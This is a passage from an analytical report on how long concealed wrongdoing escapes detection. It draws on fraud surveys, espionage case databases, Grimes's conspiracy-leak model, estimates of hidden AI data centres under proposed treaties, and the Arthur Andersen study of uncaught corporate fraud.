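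Better evidence on reporting comes from firms that already had a channel. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. According to Radical Compliance's *Holy Grail* (2018), firms with more reports had 6.9 per cent fewer material lawsuits pending over the next three years, and paid 20.4 per cent less in total settlements when such lawsuits arose. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch argue that many reports may mean that managers are trying to deal with problems early, rather than that the firm has many problems. These results are also correlations, and they concern lawsuits and settlements rather than how long frauds last. But they suggest that a channel's value depends on whether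 people use it, which a comparison of firms with and without channels cannot show.

### The median has stopped falling

The median fraud in ACFE's surveys lasted 18 months in the 2016 edition, 16 in 2018, 14 in 2020 and 12 in 2022, and the figure has stayed at 12 since. Anti-fraud controls became more common over much of the same period. Between the 2012 and 2022 editions, the share of victim organisations with a hotline rose from 54 to 70 per cent, and the share that trained employees to recognise fraud rose from 47 to 61 per cent.

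The spread of controls may have shortened frauds, but a change in the mix of victims could also have lowered the median, as it could for Mandiant. In the 2026 data, frauds at banks and other financial firms lasted only 8 months, so a larger share of these firms among the victims would lower the overall figure. The median has not fallen further since 2022, even though controls have kept spreading. Hotlines have reached 73 per cent of victims and employee training 67 per cent.

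The full distributions show little sign that rounding to 12 months hid a continuing decline. Organisations caught 48 per cent of the recorded frauds within a year in the 2020 edition, 54 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2026.

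## Case databases: spies and insiders

Spies are a harder test of oversight than most workplace thieves because a foreign intelligence service usually helps keep the operation hidden. Among the Americans known to have passed on secrets since 1990, a quarter did so for five years or more. This figure comes from researchers who record the same facts about each case they collect. Their samples are much smaller than those of the fraud surveys.

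### American spies since 1947

In 1985 the US Navy learned that John Walker, a radioman who worked with its codes, had been spying for 20 years. The US Defense Department responded by founding a research centre on personnel security, which built a database of American spies from press reports, books and other public sources. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in the database. Besides convicted spies, they include people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear.

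| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Long careers (5 years or more) as a share of those who passed information | 40% | 42% | 25% |

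Since 1990, 48 people have passed information, and 12 of them continued for at least five years. If the first secret a spy hands over can do serious harm, investigators were in time only for the 28 per cent of spies they intercepted before any handover.

The share of long careers fell from 37 to 26 to 18 per cent, which Herbig welcomes. The drop from 37 to 26 came entirely from interceptions, because many young servicemen in the 1980s tried to sell secrets and failed. Among people who did pass information, long careers were about as common in the 1980s as before.

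A volunteer spy has to approach a buyer, and 39 per cent of those who began in the 1980s did so by contacting a foreign embassy. The FBI watches the entrances of likely embassies and tries to tap their telephones. Interceptions are therefore evidence of how well investigators detect first contact, but they provide little evidence of how well investigators find spies who get past that stage.

The fall since 1990 is partly an effect of when the count ended, because someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by the end of 2015. Among earlier spies, 41 per cent lasted five years or more. If spies since 1990 were just as hard to catch, started at an even pace and continued until caught, then under the constant-rate model only about 31 per cent of those found by the end of 2015, or 15 of the 48, would have lasted that long. The actual number is 12, and chance could easily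 account for the difference.

The kinds of offence also changed. Seven of the attempts since 1990 were leaks to the public, usually through journalists, and none of the earlier ones were. A leak becomes visible when it is published. If all seven leakers had short careers, excluding them would raise the share of long careers since 1990 from 25 to 29 per cent.

In all three periods, spies who passed information were most likely to stop or be caught in their first year. Among those who began before 1980, 23 per cent stopped or were caught in the first year, as did about 15 per cent of those still active in each of the next four years. For those who began in 1990 or later, the figures were 29 and 23 per cent. A mixture of careless and careful spies would produce this pattern, because the careless ones drop out first. By the same calculation, the median career was nearly four years for spies who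 began before 1990 and a little over two years for those who began later. The shorter figure is still about twice the median for workplace fraud.

These figures are the lengths of spying careers. The detection lag can be much longer if a spy stops before anyone notices. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, disclosed a plan for his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf in the spring of 2001. British police found the plan around three years later, on a disk in the London home of a man who ran a jihadist website. Abujihaad's former roommate, under arrest over a separate plot, later told investigators that news of the website operator's arrest had upset Abujihaad. The authorities arrested Abujihaad in March 2007. The leak itself may have taken only months, but the ships had long since made the voyage when police found the disk, and any attack based on the plan would already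 have happened.

### How spies come to light

Herbig notes that public accounts are often deliberately vague about counterintelligence, so the database cannot reliably show what share of spies each method caught. Spies are discovered in several ways. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, and two unrelated arrests led to Abujihaad's discovery. Other spies are caught through routine checks, their own mistakes or a source inside the foreign service that employs them. Three of the most damaging American cases involved a combination of these methods.

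Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. Within about a year the CIA knew it was losing its Soviet sources at an alarming rate, but not why. In 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and a colleague reported his unexplained wealth. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators eventually noticed that large deposits in his bank accounts followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

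Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI and sold secrets to Moscow between 1979 and 2001, with long pauses. His information led directly to the execution of several American agents, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Worst Cases of Espionage in US History* (2023). In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that he suspected Hanssen of spying, but the bureau did not follow up. Hanssen searched the FBI's computer files for signs that he was under suspicion, while investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. They identified Hanssen only after the FBI bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file contained a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints.

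Ana Montes, a senior analyst of Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985. A colleague reported her in 1996, and a security officer interviewed her but found too little evidence to pursue the case. In 2000 the same officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and realised that Montes fitted the description. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

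Someone had named Ames, Hanssen and Montes as suspects at least four years before each was arrested. If the first such report counts as detection, detection took about 4 years for Ames and 11 years each for Hanssen and Montes. Their arrests took about 9, 21 and 16 years. Much of the delay therefore came after someone had correctly suspected them, because the agencies failed to act. The CIA had also noticed the damage Ames was causing long before it could identify him. These cases are not typical, since they are famous partly for how long they lasted, but they show that an alarm may achieve little unless someone has the time and authority to pursue it.

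### Spies missing from the database

Intercepted messages provide a check on case databases because they can reveal spies who were never arrested. During and after the Second World War, American codebreakers worked on Soviet intelligence cables in the Venona project. The cables, mostly from the 1940s, referred to far more American sources than the courts convicted. Many appear only under cover names that nobody has matched to a person. Even when investigators identified someone, prosecutors could seldom use the cables without revealing that the codes were broken, and the government did not publish them until 1995.

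Venona therefore shows that lists of known spies are incomplete, both because some spies are never identified and because the authorities keep quiet about others. The cables cannot be used to estimate the share missing in later decades, because most of them predate the first cases in Herbig's database. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly further cases that the authorities have not made public, and still more that they have not uncovered. An earlier edition, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), covered 150 cases. History News Network quotes that edition's warning that government records held more, which only a small group of people with security clearance could see.

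*Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) applied the methods of the American studies to court convictions in Europe from 2010 to 2021. Jonsson had earlier studied 62 people, 42 of them convicted, and called the convictions "the tip of an iceberg", according to the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that the agency has since extended the count to 70 convicted spies, 47 of whom had links to Russia. The 70 spies come from 20 countries, and Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that the researchers suspect many unreported cases.

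Convictions also depend on whether a government wants to prosecute. Estonia had half of the European convictions in the decade to 2021, and the three Baltic states had nearly two thirds. According to The Geopost, the Swedish researchers attributed this mainly to the Baltic states' desire to expose Russian spying and show that they could catch spies. A country that prefers to expel spies or quietly dismiss them would look safer in such a count, even if it had just as many.

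Very long espionage careers have continued since the Cold War, as recent European cases show. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin’s spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory at Estonia's most prestigious university, had spied for Moscow for 14 years before the authorities caught him. *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (Swedish Security Service, 2023) reports that a Swedish court found that two men, one of whom had worked for the Security Service, had spied for Russian military intelligence for ten years.

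The Swedish case also shows that much of a spy's career can come after the first suspicion. According to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage*, the investigation began in 2017, and the two men were detained in September and November 2021. If the ten years of spying ended with the first detention, about six of them came before the investigation began and up to four came during it. The investigators may not have known at first whom they were looking for, or may have needed time to gather evidence that would hold up in court.

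### Fraud by insiders at financial firms

Company insiders are easier to study than spies, because police files record when many of the crimes began. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT computer security programme, used US Secret Service files to examine 67 cases of insider fraud, mostly at American financial firms. In the 47 cases with dates for the main events, employees had worked for the firm for more than five years on average before they began to steal. The firm then took an average of almost 32 months to notice, and nearly five more to ask the police for help.

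The median case lasted 32 months, which is close to the average. That is nearly three times the 12-month median in ACFE's survey, probably mainly because almost all of the CERT cases ended in a conviction. Cummings and colleagues point out that firms often avoid prosecution when the sums are small or the publicity would hurt them, which removes many short frauds from the sample. The constant-rate model would put the average well above the median, so the closeness of the two is another sign that short frauds are missing.

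Frauds by managers lasted 33 months and those by other staff 18, in line with the effect of rank in ACFE's data. These figures cannot come from the same calculation as the overall average of 32 months, since managers committed only about half of the frauds. Accountants who were not managers escaped detection for 41 months, longer than managers, so access to the books may matter as much as seniority.

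The CERT cases suggest that thieves can gain time by stealing slowly. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost an average of about $479,000, only a quarter more than shorter ones, so the thieves who lasted longer took much less per month. In ACFE's survey, by contrast, the monthly loss was similar for short and long frauds. The CERT researchers found no definite correlation between length and damage, and their sample is small. But stealing slowly could plausibly help a thief avoid checks. For example, if a manager has to approve any payment above $10,000, the thief can stay below that sum.

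Slow theft also gives the firm more chances to notice. The longer frauds involved an average of 58 thefts, excluding one case with 756. If each theft had carried an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, only one thief in twenty would have committed 58 without being discovered. Half of the recorded frauds were this long, so the usual chance of discovery per theft must have been much lower. Repeated small violations are easy to catch only if the checks have a reasonable chance of recognising each one.

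Routine and impromptu audits exposed 41 per cent of the cases. Software is known to have helped detect only 6 per cent. More than half of the thieves used access that the firm had given them at some point, so they needed no technical skill to avoid detection by software. A monitoring system may not be able to distinguish an authorised employee's honest change to a customer's account from a dishonest one. However, the cases are at least 14 years old, and monitoring software has spread and improved since then.

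### The theft of Google's AI secrets

A more recent case occurred at Google, a company with far greater technical resources. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about its AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded an AI company in China while still working for Google. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, resigned less than two weeks later, and was arrested in March 2024.

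Ding was arrested 22 months after his first upload, so the detection lag was at most 22 months. He still worked at Google 19 months after that upload, so the company probably didn't understand what he was doing until near the end of that period. By comparison, the median detection lag for North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases was 122 days.

Ding was not an especially skilled thief either. The judge in his case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of proof that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned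 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The uploads ended 11 months before the arrest. After that, Google could still try to stop Ding from using or sharing the files, but it could no longer prevent the copying. To prevent any of it, Google would have had to notice the uploads during the year they took place, and to prevent all of it, Google would have had to stop the first one.

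## Histories and theory: how large secret programmes come to light

Linwei Ding acted alone when he copied Google's files, but a secret state programme can involve thousands of people, any of whom might talk. Size probably makes exposure more likely, but the known cases are too few and too varied to show by how much. A hidden AI project might also need few people. Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements therefore concentrate on finding chips and data centres. They estimate how large a project a state could hide, but rarely how long it could stay hidden.

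### Four government secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives dates and headcounts for three American government secrets. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after it was known to work. The FBI's laboratory kept using forensic methods that one of its own scientists had shown to be unsound. Through PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' communications. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, makes a fourth case. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

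| Secret | Start | Earlier warning | Public exposure | People, at most | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Soviet spies, during the war | 1945 | 129,000 | The government announced it |
| Tuskegee study | 1947 | Ethical objections, mid-1960s | 1972 | 6,700 | A health service employee told the press |
| FBI laboratory | 1992 | Letters to superiors, from 1992 | 1998 | 500 | A laboratory scientist exposed it |
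| PRISM | 2007 | Leaks about related surveillance, from 2006 | 2013 | 30,000 | A contractor leaked documents |

The largest programme stayed out of the newspapers until the government chose to reveal it, and the smallest was exposed as quickly as PRISM, which involved up to 60 times as many people. Four famous cases cannot establish a trend, and the start dates are debatable. Grimes counts the FBI case from 1992, when the bureau had evidence of the problem. Counting from 1932, when its laboratory was founded, would make the duration 66 years instead of six.

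A rival intelligence service may learn of a programme long before the public does. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project while it was under way. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that the American public learned of the project after the bombing of Hiroshima, and that the government released an official history, the Smyth Report, five days after the attack. A service that discovers a secret may keep quiet to protect its source, as the Americans did with Venona. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor at Al Kibar before the public knew it existed. Counting the time until public exposure can therefore greatly overstate how long a programme escaped detection by rivals.

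Official inspectors have a mixed record. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites, especially before the 1990s, because it concentrated on the sites that states had declared. Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War is the best-known example. Although detection was slow, all the weapons programmes behind those sites were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This record can include only programmes that eventually became known.

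*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes past success in detecting nuclear programmes to the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and the visibility of large nuclear plants. Finished weapons are much easier to hide. The US National Academies note that their radiation is easily shielded and that instruments can detect even unshielded weapons only from about 100 metres or less. Satellites and other remote methods would therefore probably miss a secret store of weapons.

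### Grimes's model of leaks

People often dismiss conspiracy theories by saying that someone would have talked. Grimes turned this argument into a formula. Suppose that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of giving the secret away in any year. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person talks is

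φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes uses φ as the yearly detection rate in the constant-rate model:

chance of exposure within *t* years = 1 − exp(−φ*t*)

To estimate *p*, Grimes assumed that each of the three secrets came out when its chance of exposure reached one half. For PRISM, which lasted six years, this makes φ 0.693/6, or about 0.116 per year. With the NSA's 30,000 staff, that gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study gives 4.20 in a million and the FBI laboratory 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest value, which favours the conspirators.

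With that value, the formula gives a median life of six years for a secret shared by 30,000 people. Grimes calculated *p* from the PRISM case, so this figure only reproduces that case and is not a prediction.

Grimes then applied the formula to popular conspiracy theories. If the moon landings had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known, the chance of exposure would have reached 95 per cent within 3.7 years. To keep the chance below 5 per cent for ten years, a conspiracy could have at most 1,257 members.

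The original paper contained an error, which Grimes corrected five weeks later in *Correction* (2016). The original formula multiplied the current value of φ by the whole time elapsed, which works only if the number of people stays the same. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the risk year by year, and Grimes used it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The correction did not change the results for groups of constant size, including those above.

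The corrected formula still has another problem. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the formula needs at least three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. With 411,000 independent people and Grimes's *p*, the expected number of leaks is about 1.7 a year, and the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent in 1.8 years, not the 3.7 years the formula gives. The formula therefore makes very large conspiracies look more durable than its own assumptions imply. The difference is negligible for groups of a few thousand or fewer.

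Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". The formula supports this less strongly than the wording suggests. For 1,000 people, the chance of exposure takes more than 12 years to reach 5 per cent and about 170 years to reach 50 per cent.

### How far to trust the model

Each estimate of *p* rests on a single event. If a secret with a constant detection rate comes out after six years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median time to detection runs from about one year to more than 160. Grimes's three estimates also differ by up to a factor of 60. For a conspiracy of 500 people, the value from the FBI case gives a median of six years, and the value from PRISM gives 339 years.

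The headcounts are even less certain. Grimes used the total staff of each institution, although most of the NSA's employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people know a secret, and that a few hundred might have been enough to fake a moon landing. Hagen also cites the philosopher Dentith's objection that no conspirator exposed any of the three secrets. Each came out through someone who worked at or for the institution and discovered what others were doing. The relevant headcount is therefore the number of people who could find out, which nobody has counted.

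Grimes accepts that using only exposed conspiracies may make *p* too high, but argues that his generous headcounts more than make up for this. A larger headcount lowers the estimate of *p*, but Grimes also counted every NASA employee as a conspirator, which raises the predicted chance of exposure. If the share of staff who know the secret is about the same at NASA as at the institution used to estimate *p*, these two effects cancel out, and the bias from using only exposed conspiracies remains.

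The model also assumes that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded because he had proof. In the Tuskegee case, a group of Black professionals sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened.

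Grimes calculated *p* from the dates when secrets came out, so *p* already allows for failed leaks in those three cases. But it does not apply to a secret that is easier or harder to prove. Few secret programmes leave a public record like that of the Tuskegee researchers, who had published their results in medical journals, where anyone who doubted the accusation could look them up.

Leaks are also not independent of one another. The government prosecuted Drake, which may have deterred his colleagues from speaking up. A successful leak could encourage others to come forward. People who share a secret are also under the same pressures, such as the threat of prison or a belief that the work protects their country, so a loyal group of 1,000 may be less likely to leak than a resentful group of 50.

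Finally, the model leaves out outsiders who are looking for the secret. If they have their own detection rate, it adds to φ, and in a small group it can be by far the larger of the two. This may explain why workplace frauds with three or more culprits lasted as long as those with one. Even with the value from the FBI case, three people would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of a leak each year, but more than half of the frauds in ACFE's survey came to light within a year. Auditors, colleagues and customers would therefore have found nearly all of them. Under the model, the number of conspirators begins to matter only when it reaches the hundreds or thousands.

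### How large an AI project a state could hide

Researchers have drafted several binding limits on AI development comparable to the nuclear treaties, though governments have proposed none. A state that signed one might cheat, and according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. The only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and the research needs relatively few chips. It may also need few people, especially if AI systems do much of the work.

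Whistleblowers could still expose a project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that staff might come forward because they fear the technology themselves. It also raises the idea of paying them, though a government might see this as bribing its citizens to betray it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join.

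Physical searches work best for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs of data centres fade at smaller sizes. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
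| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely on a test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

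Other methods have similar limits. Electricity records can reveal a steady load of 10 megawatts, but a load of 0.1 megawatts is no larger than that of millions of ordinary businesses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) group ten verification methods partly by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country or require its permission.

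A site is harder to detect when a state tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Some aircraft carrier reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to power the site without the public grid.

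*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding a data centre under the sea would be expensive and slow, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since the equipment could arrive in normal shipments and the staff would attract no attention.

Because searching for buildings is difficult, many proposals start with the chips. A few companies make nearly all of them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Public sources identify the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's AI chips, out of about 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster,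 since one actor is unlikely to hold them all.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a state could hide a smaller share. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly, and investigators trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group's more detailed estimate, quoted in a comment on its follow-up post, *Plan A*, is that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The group gives this range an 80 per cent chance of being right, but says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

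The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is more optimistic about detecting one type of evasion, in which a training run is split across many sites, each too small to attract attention. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret under its proposed agreement. That conclusion does not cover how long a single disguised site could last, and the draft agreement itself acknowledges that states may find secret projects difficult to detect.

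None of these estimates measures how long a project goes undetected. The closest figure is the AI Futures Project's calculation, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a country with only the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is an estimate of the time until harm, and if it is right, inspectors would have years to find the project, as they did with secret nuclear programmes.

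Breaking an agreement could take far less time. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 calculations per second. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the lowest limit in three days, a limit of 10^25 in about a month, and the highest in nearly eight years. A project that stayed secret for six years, as PRISM did, could therefore exceed the lowest limit hundreds of times over without reaching the highest.

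## Estimates of the share that is never caught: corporate fraud and cartels

Any list of secret programmes leaves out the ones that stayed secret. However, economists have estimated how much fraud by large American companies goes uncaught, because about a fifth of these companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny in 2001. Their best estimate is that two thirds of such frauds are never detected. There was no comparable event for cartels, and economists cannot tell from the dates of convicted cartels how many others escaped.

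### The Arthur Andersen experiment

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of the large listed companies in the United States. One was the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear that these companies were also hiding fraud. Journalists and short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) also had a strong incentive to look for fraud at these companies.

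In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this burst of scrutiny to estimate the detection likelihood. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way when Andersen fell, so the scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

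Suppose that a share *F* of Andersen's clients had committed fraud, and that each fraud had a chance *D* of coming to light. The share of clients exposed is then *F* × *D*. For the other companies, call the same two quantities *f* and *d*. Researchers can observe only the exposed shares, and the ratio between them is

*R* = (*f* × *d*) / (*F* × *D*)

Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other companies, so *f* equals *F* and the two cancel. They also assume that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients, so *D* is 1. The ratio *R* then equals *d*, the likelihood of detection in normal times.

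Dyck and colleagues calculated this ratio for four measures of misconduct. Two concern securities fraud, which means misleading investors by making a false statement or leaving out an important fact. Another covers accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The counts in the table are calculated from the totals, group sizes and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

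| Measure of misconduct | Exposed among 353 former Andersen clients | Exposed among 2,404 other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts later corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

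Their best estimate of the detection likelihood is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but may miss other kinds of securities fraud. For example, the auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with its rival Christie's without telling its shareholders, and an auditor could hardly have learned of the price fixing from the accounts. Combining all four measures gives 0.38.

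Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 per cent of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If a third of such frauds are ever detected, about 10 per cent of these companies were committing one in any given year (confidence interval 7 to 14 per cent).

The 10 per cent figure relies on a detection likelihood of 0.33, which was estimated from other kinds of misconduct. Of the 189 cases used in that estimate, 168 are corrected accounts, which Dyck and colleagues do not classify as fraud. Using the 0.47 estimated from shareholder lawsuits instead, the share of companies committing securities fraud would be about 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues would answer that 0.47 is too high, because the scrutiny of Andersen's clients focused on their accounts and probably missed many other frauds. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how many frauds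 the scrutiny missed.

"Fraud" here also means alleged fraud. The companies settled the lawsuits, for at least $3 million each, before any court reached a verdict, so nobody established whether the managers had meant to deceive. Some of the cases may have involved gross negligence or honest mistakes. The companies had a strong reason to settle, because insurance for directors and officers does not pay if a court convicts the people it covers.

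### If the assumptions are wrong

Rearranging the formula shows how much each assumption matters:

*d* = *R* × *D* × (*F*/*f*)

The estimated detection likelihood in normal times is 0.33 if the scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all their frauds, but 0.23 if it exposed only 70 per cent. Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of the hidden share a lower bound because any frauds the scrutiny missed would raise it. The scrutiny probably did miss some, since according to one estimate they cite, a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who had taken the account to the new firm.

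The period was also unusual for the other companies. In an earlier study of 216 alleged frauds, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found that auditors revealed 6 per cent of the cases before the Enron and WorldCom scandals and 24 per cent afterwards. If auditors everywhere had become more alert, fraud in the comparison group was more likely than usual to be detected, and the usual hidden share is again larger than two thirds.

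An error in the other assumption could instead make the estimate of uncaught fraud too high. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the detection likelihood would be 0.5, and only half of all frauds would go uncaught. The estimate is therefore a lower bound only if Andersen's clients committed fraud no more often than other companies.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen's clients committed more misconduct than other auditors' clients, using eight measures from 1998 to 2000, and found no sign that they did. Four of the measures count only misconduct that somebody caught. These are weak evidence, because a lenient auditor would have caught less, so equal numbers of caught cases could hide more fraud among Andersen's clients. The other four are based on warning signs in the companies' published accounts, so they don't depend on anyone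 having caught the fraud.

Some evidence goes against the assumption. A 2009 study found that clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, manipulated their reported profits more than clients of rival firms' Houston offices. It also cites reports that the quality of Andersen's audits had declined before Enron fell. Dyck and colleagues repeated their comparison for companies in Texas alone and again found no difference, but the assumption remains the most uncertain part of the experiment.

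The count of exposed frauds ended after 25 months, so many of the undetected frauds at other companies may have come out later. If so, the scrutiny of former Andersen clients only sped up discovery and didn't raise the share of frauds eventually caught. Those clients should then have had fewer exposures than other companies in the following years, because their old frauds had already come out. Dyck and colleagues found similar rates in both groups between 2004 and 2006. This suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise never have been caught, although with so few cases the test could have missed a modest difference.

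Small numbers also affect the individual estimates. The figure of 0.29 is based on seven frauds that auditors exposed among Andersen's former clients, and would have been 0.41 if they had exposed five. Corrected accounts are much more numerous and give a similar detection likelihood, 0.42, for companies below the $750 million threshold.

Other methods suggest at least as much hidden misconduct. A survey of 169 finance chiefs at listed companies implied that about 18 per cent of firms misrepresent their performance. A statistical model by the economist Zakolyukina estimates that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a detection likelihood of only 0.06. Much of the gap between 0.06 and 0.33 is probably due to different definitions of misconduct, since minor adjustments to reported profits are more common and easier to hide than fraud serious enough to prompt a lawsuit.

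Dyck and colleagues estimate that the average uncaught fraud costs a company's shareholders 11 per cent of the value of their shares, compared with 25 per cent for a caught one. Hiding a fraud can itself be expensive. The Japanese company Olympus concealed a loss of $730 million for 20 years, partly by making bad acquisitions that cost it another $300 million.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

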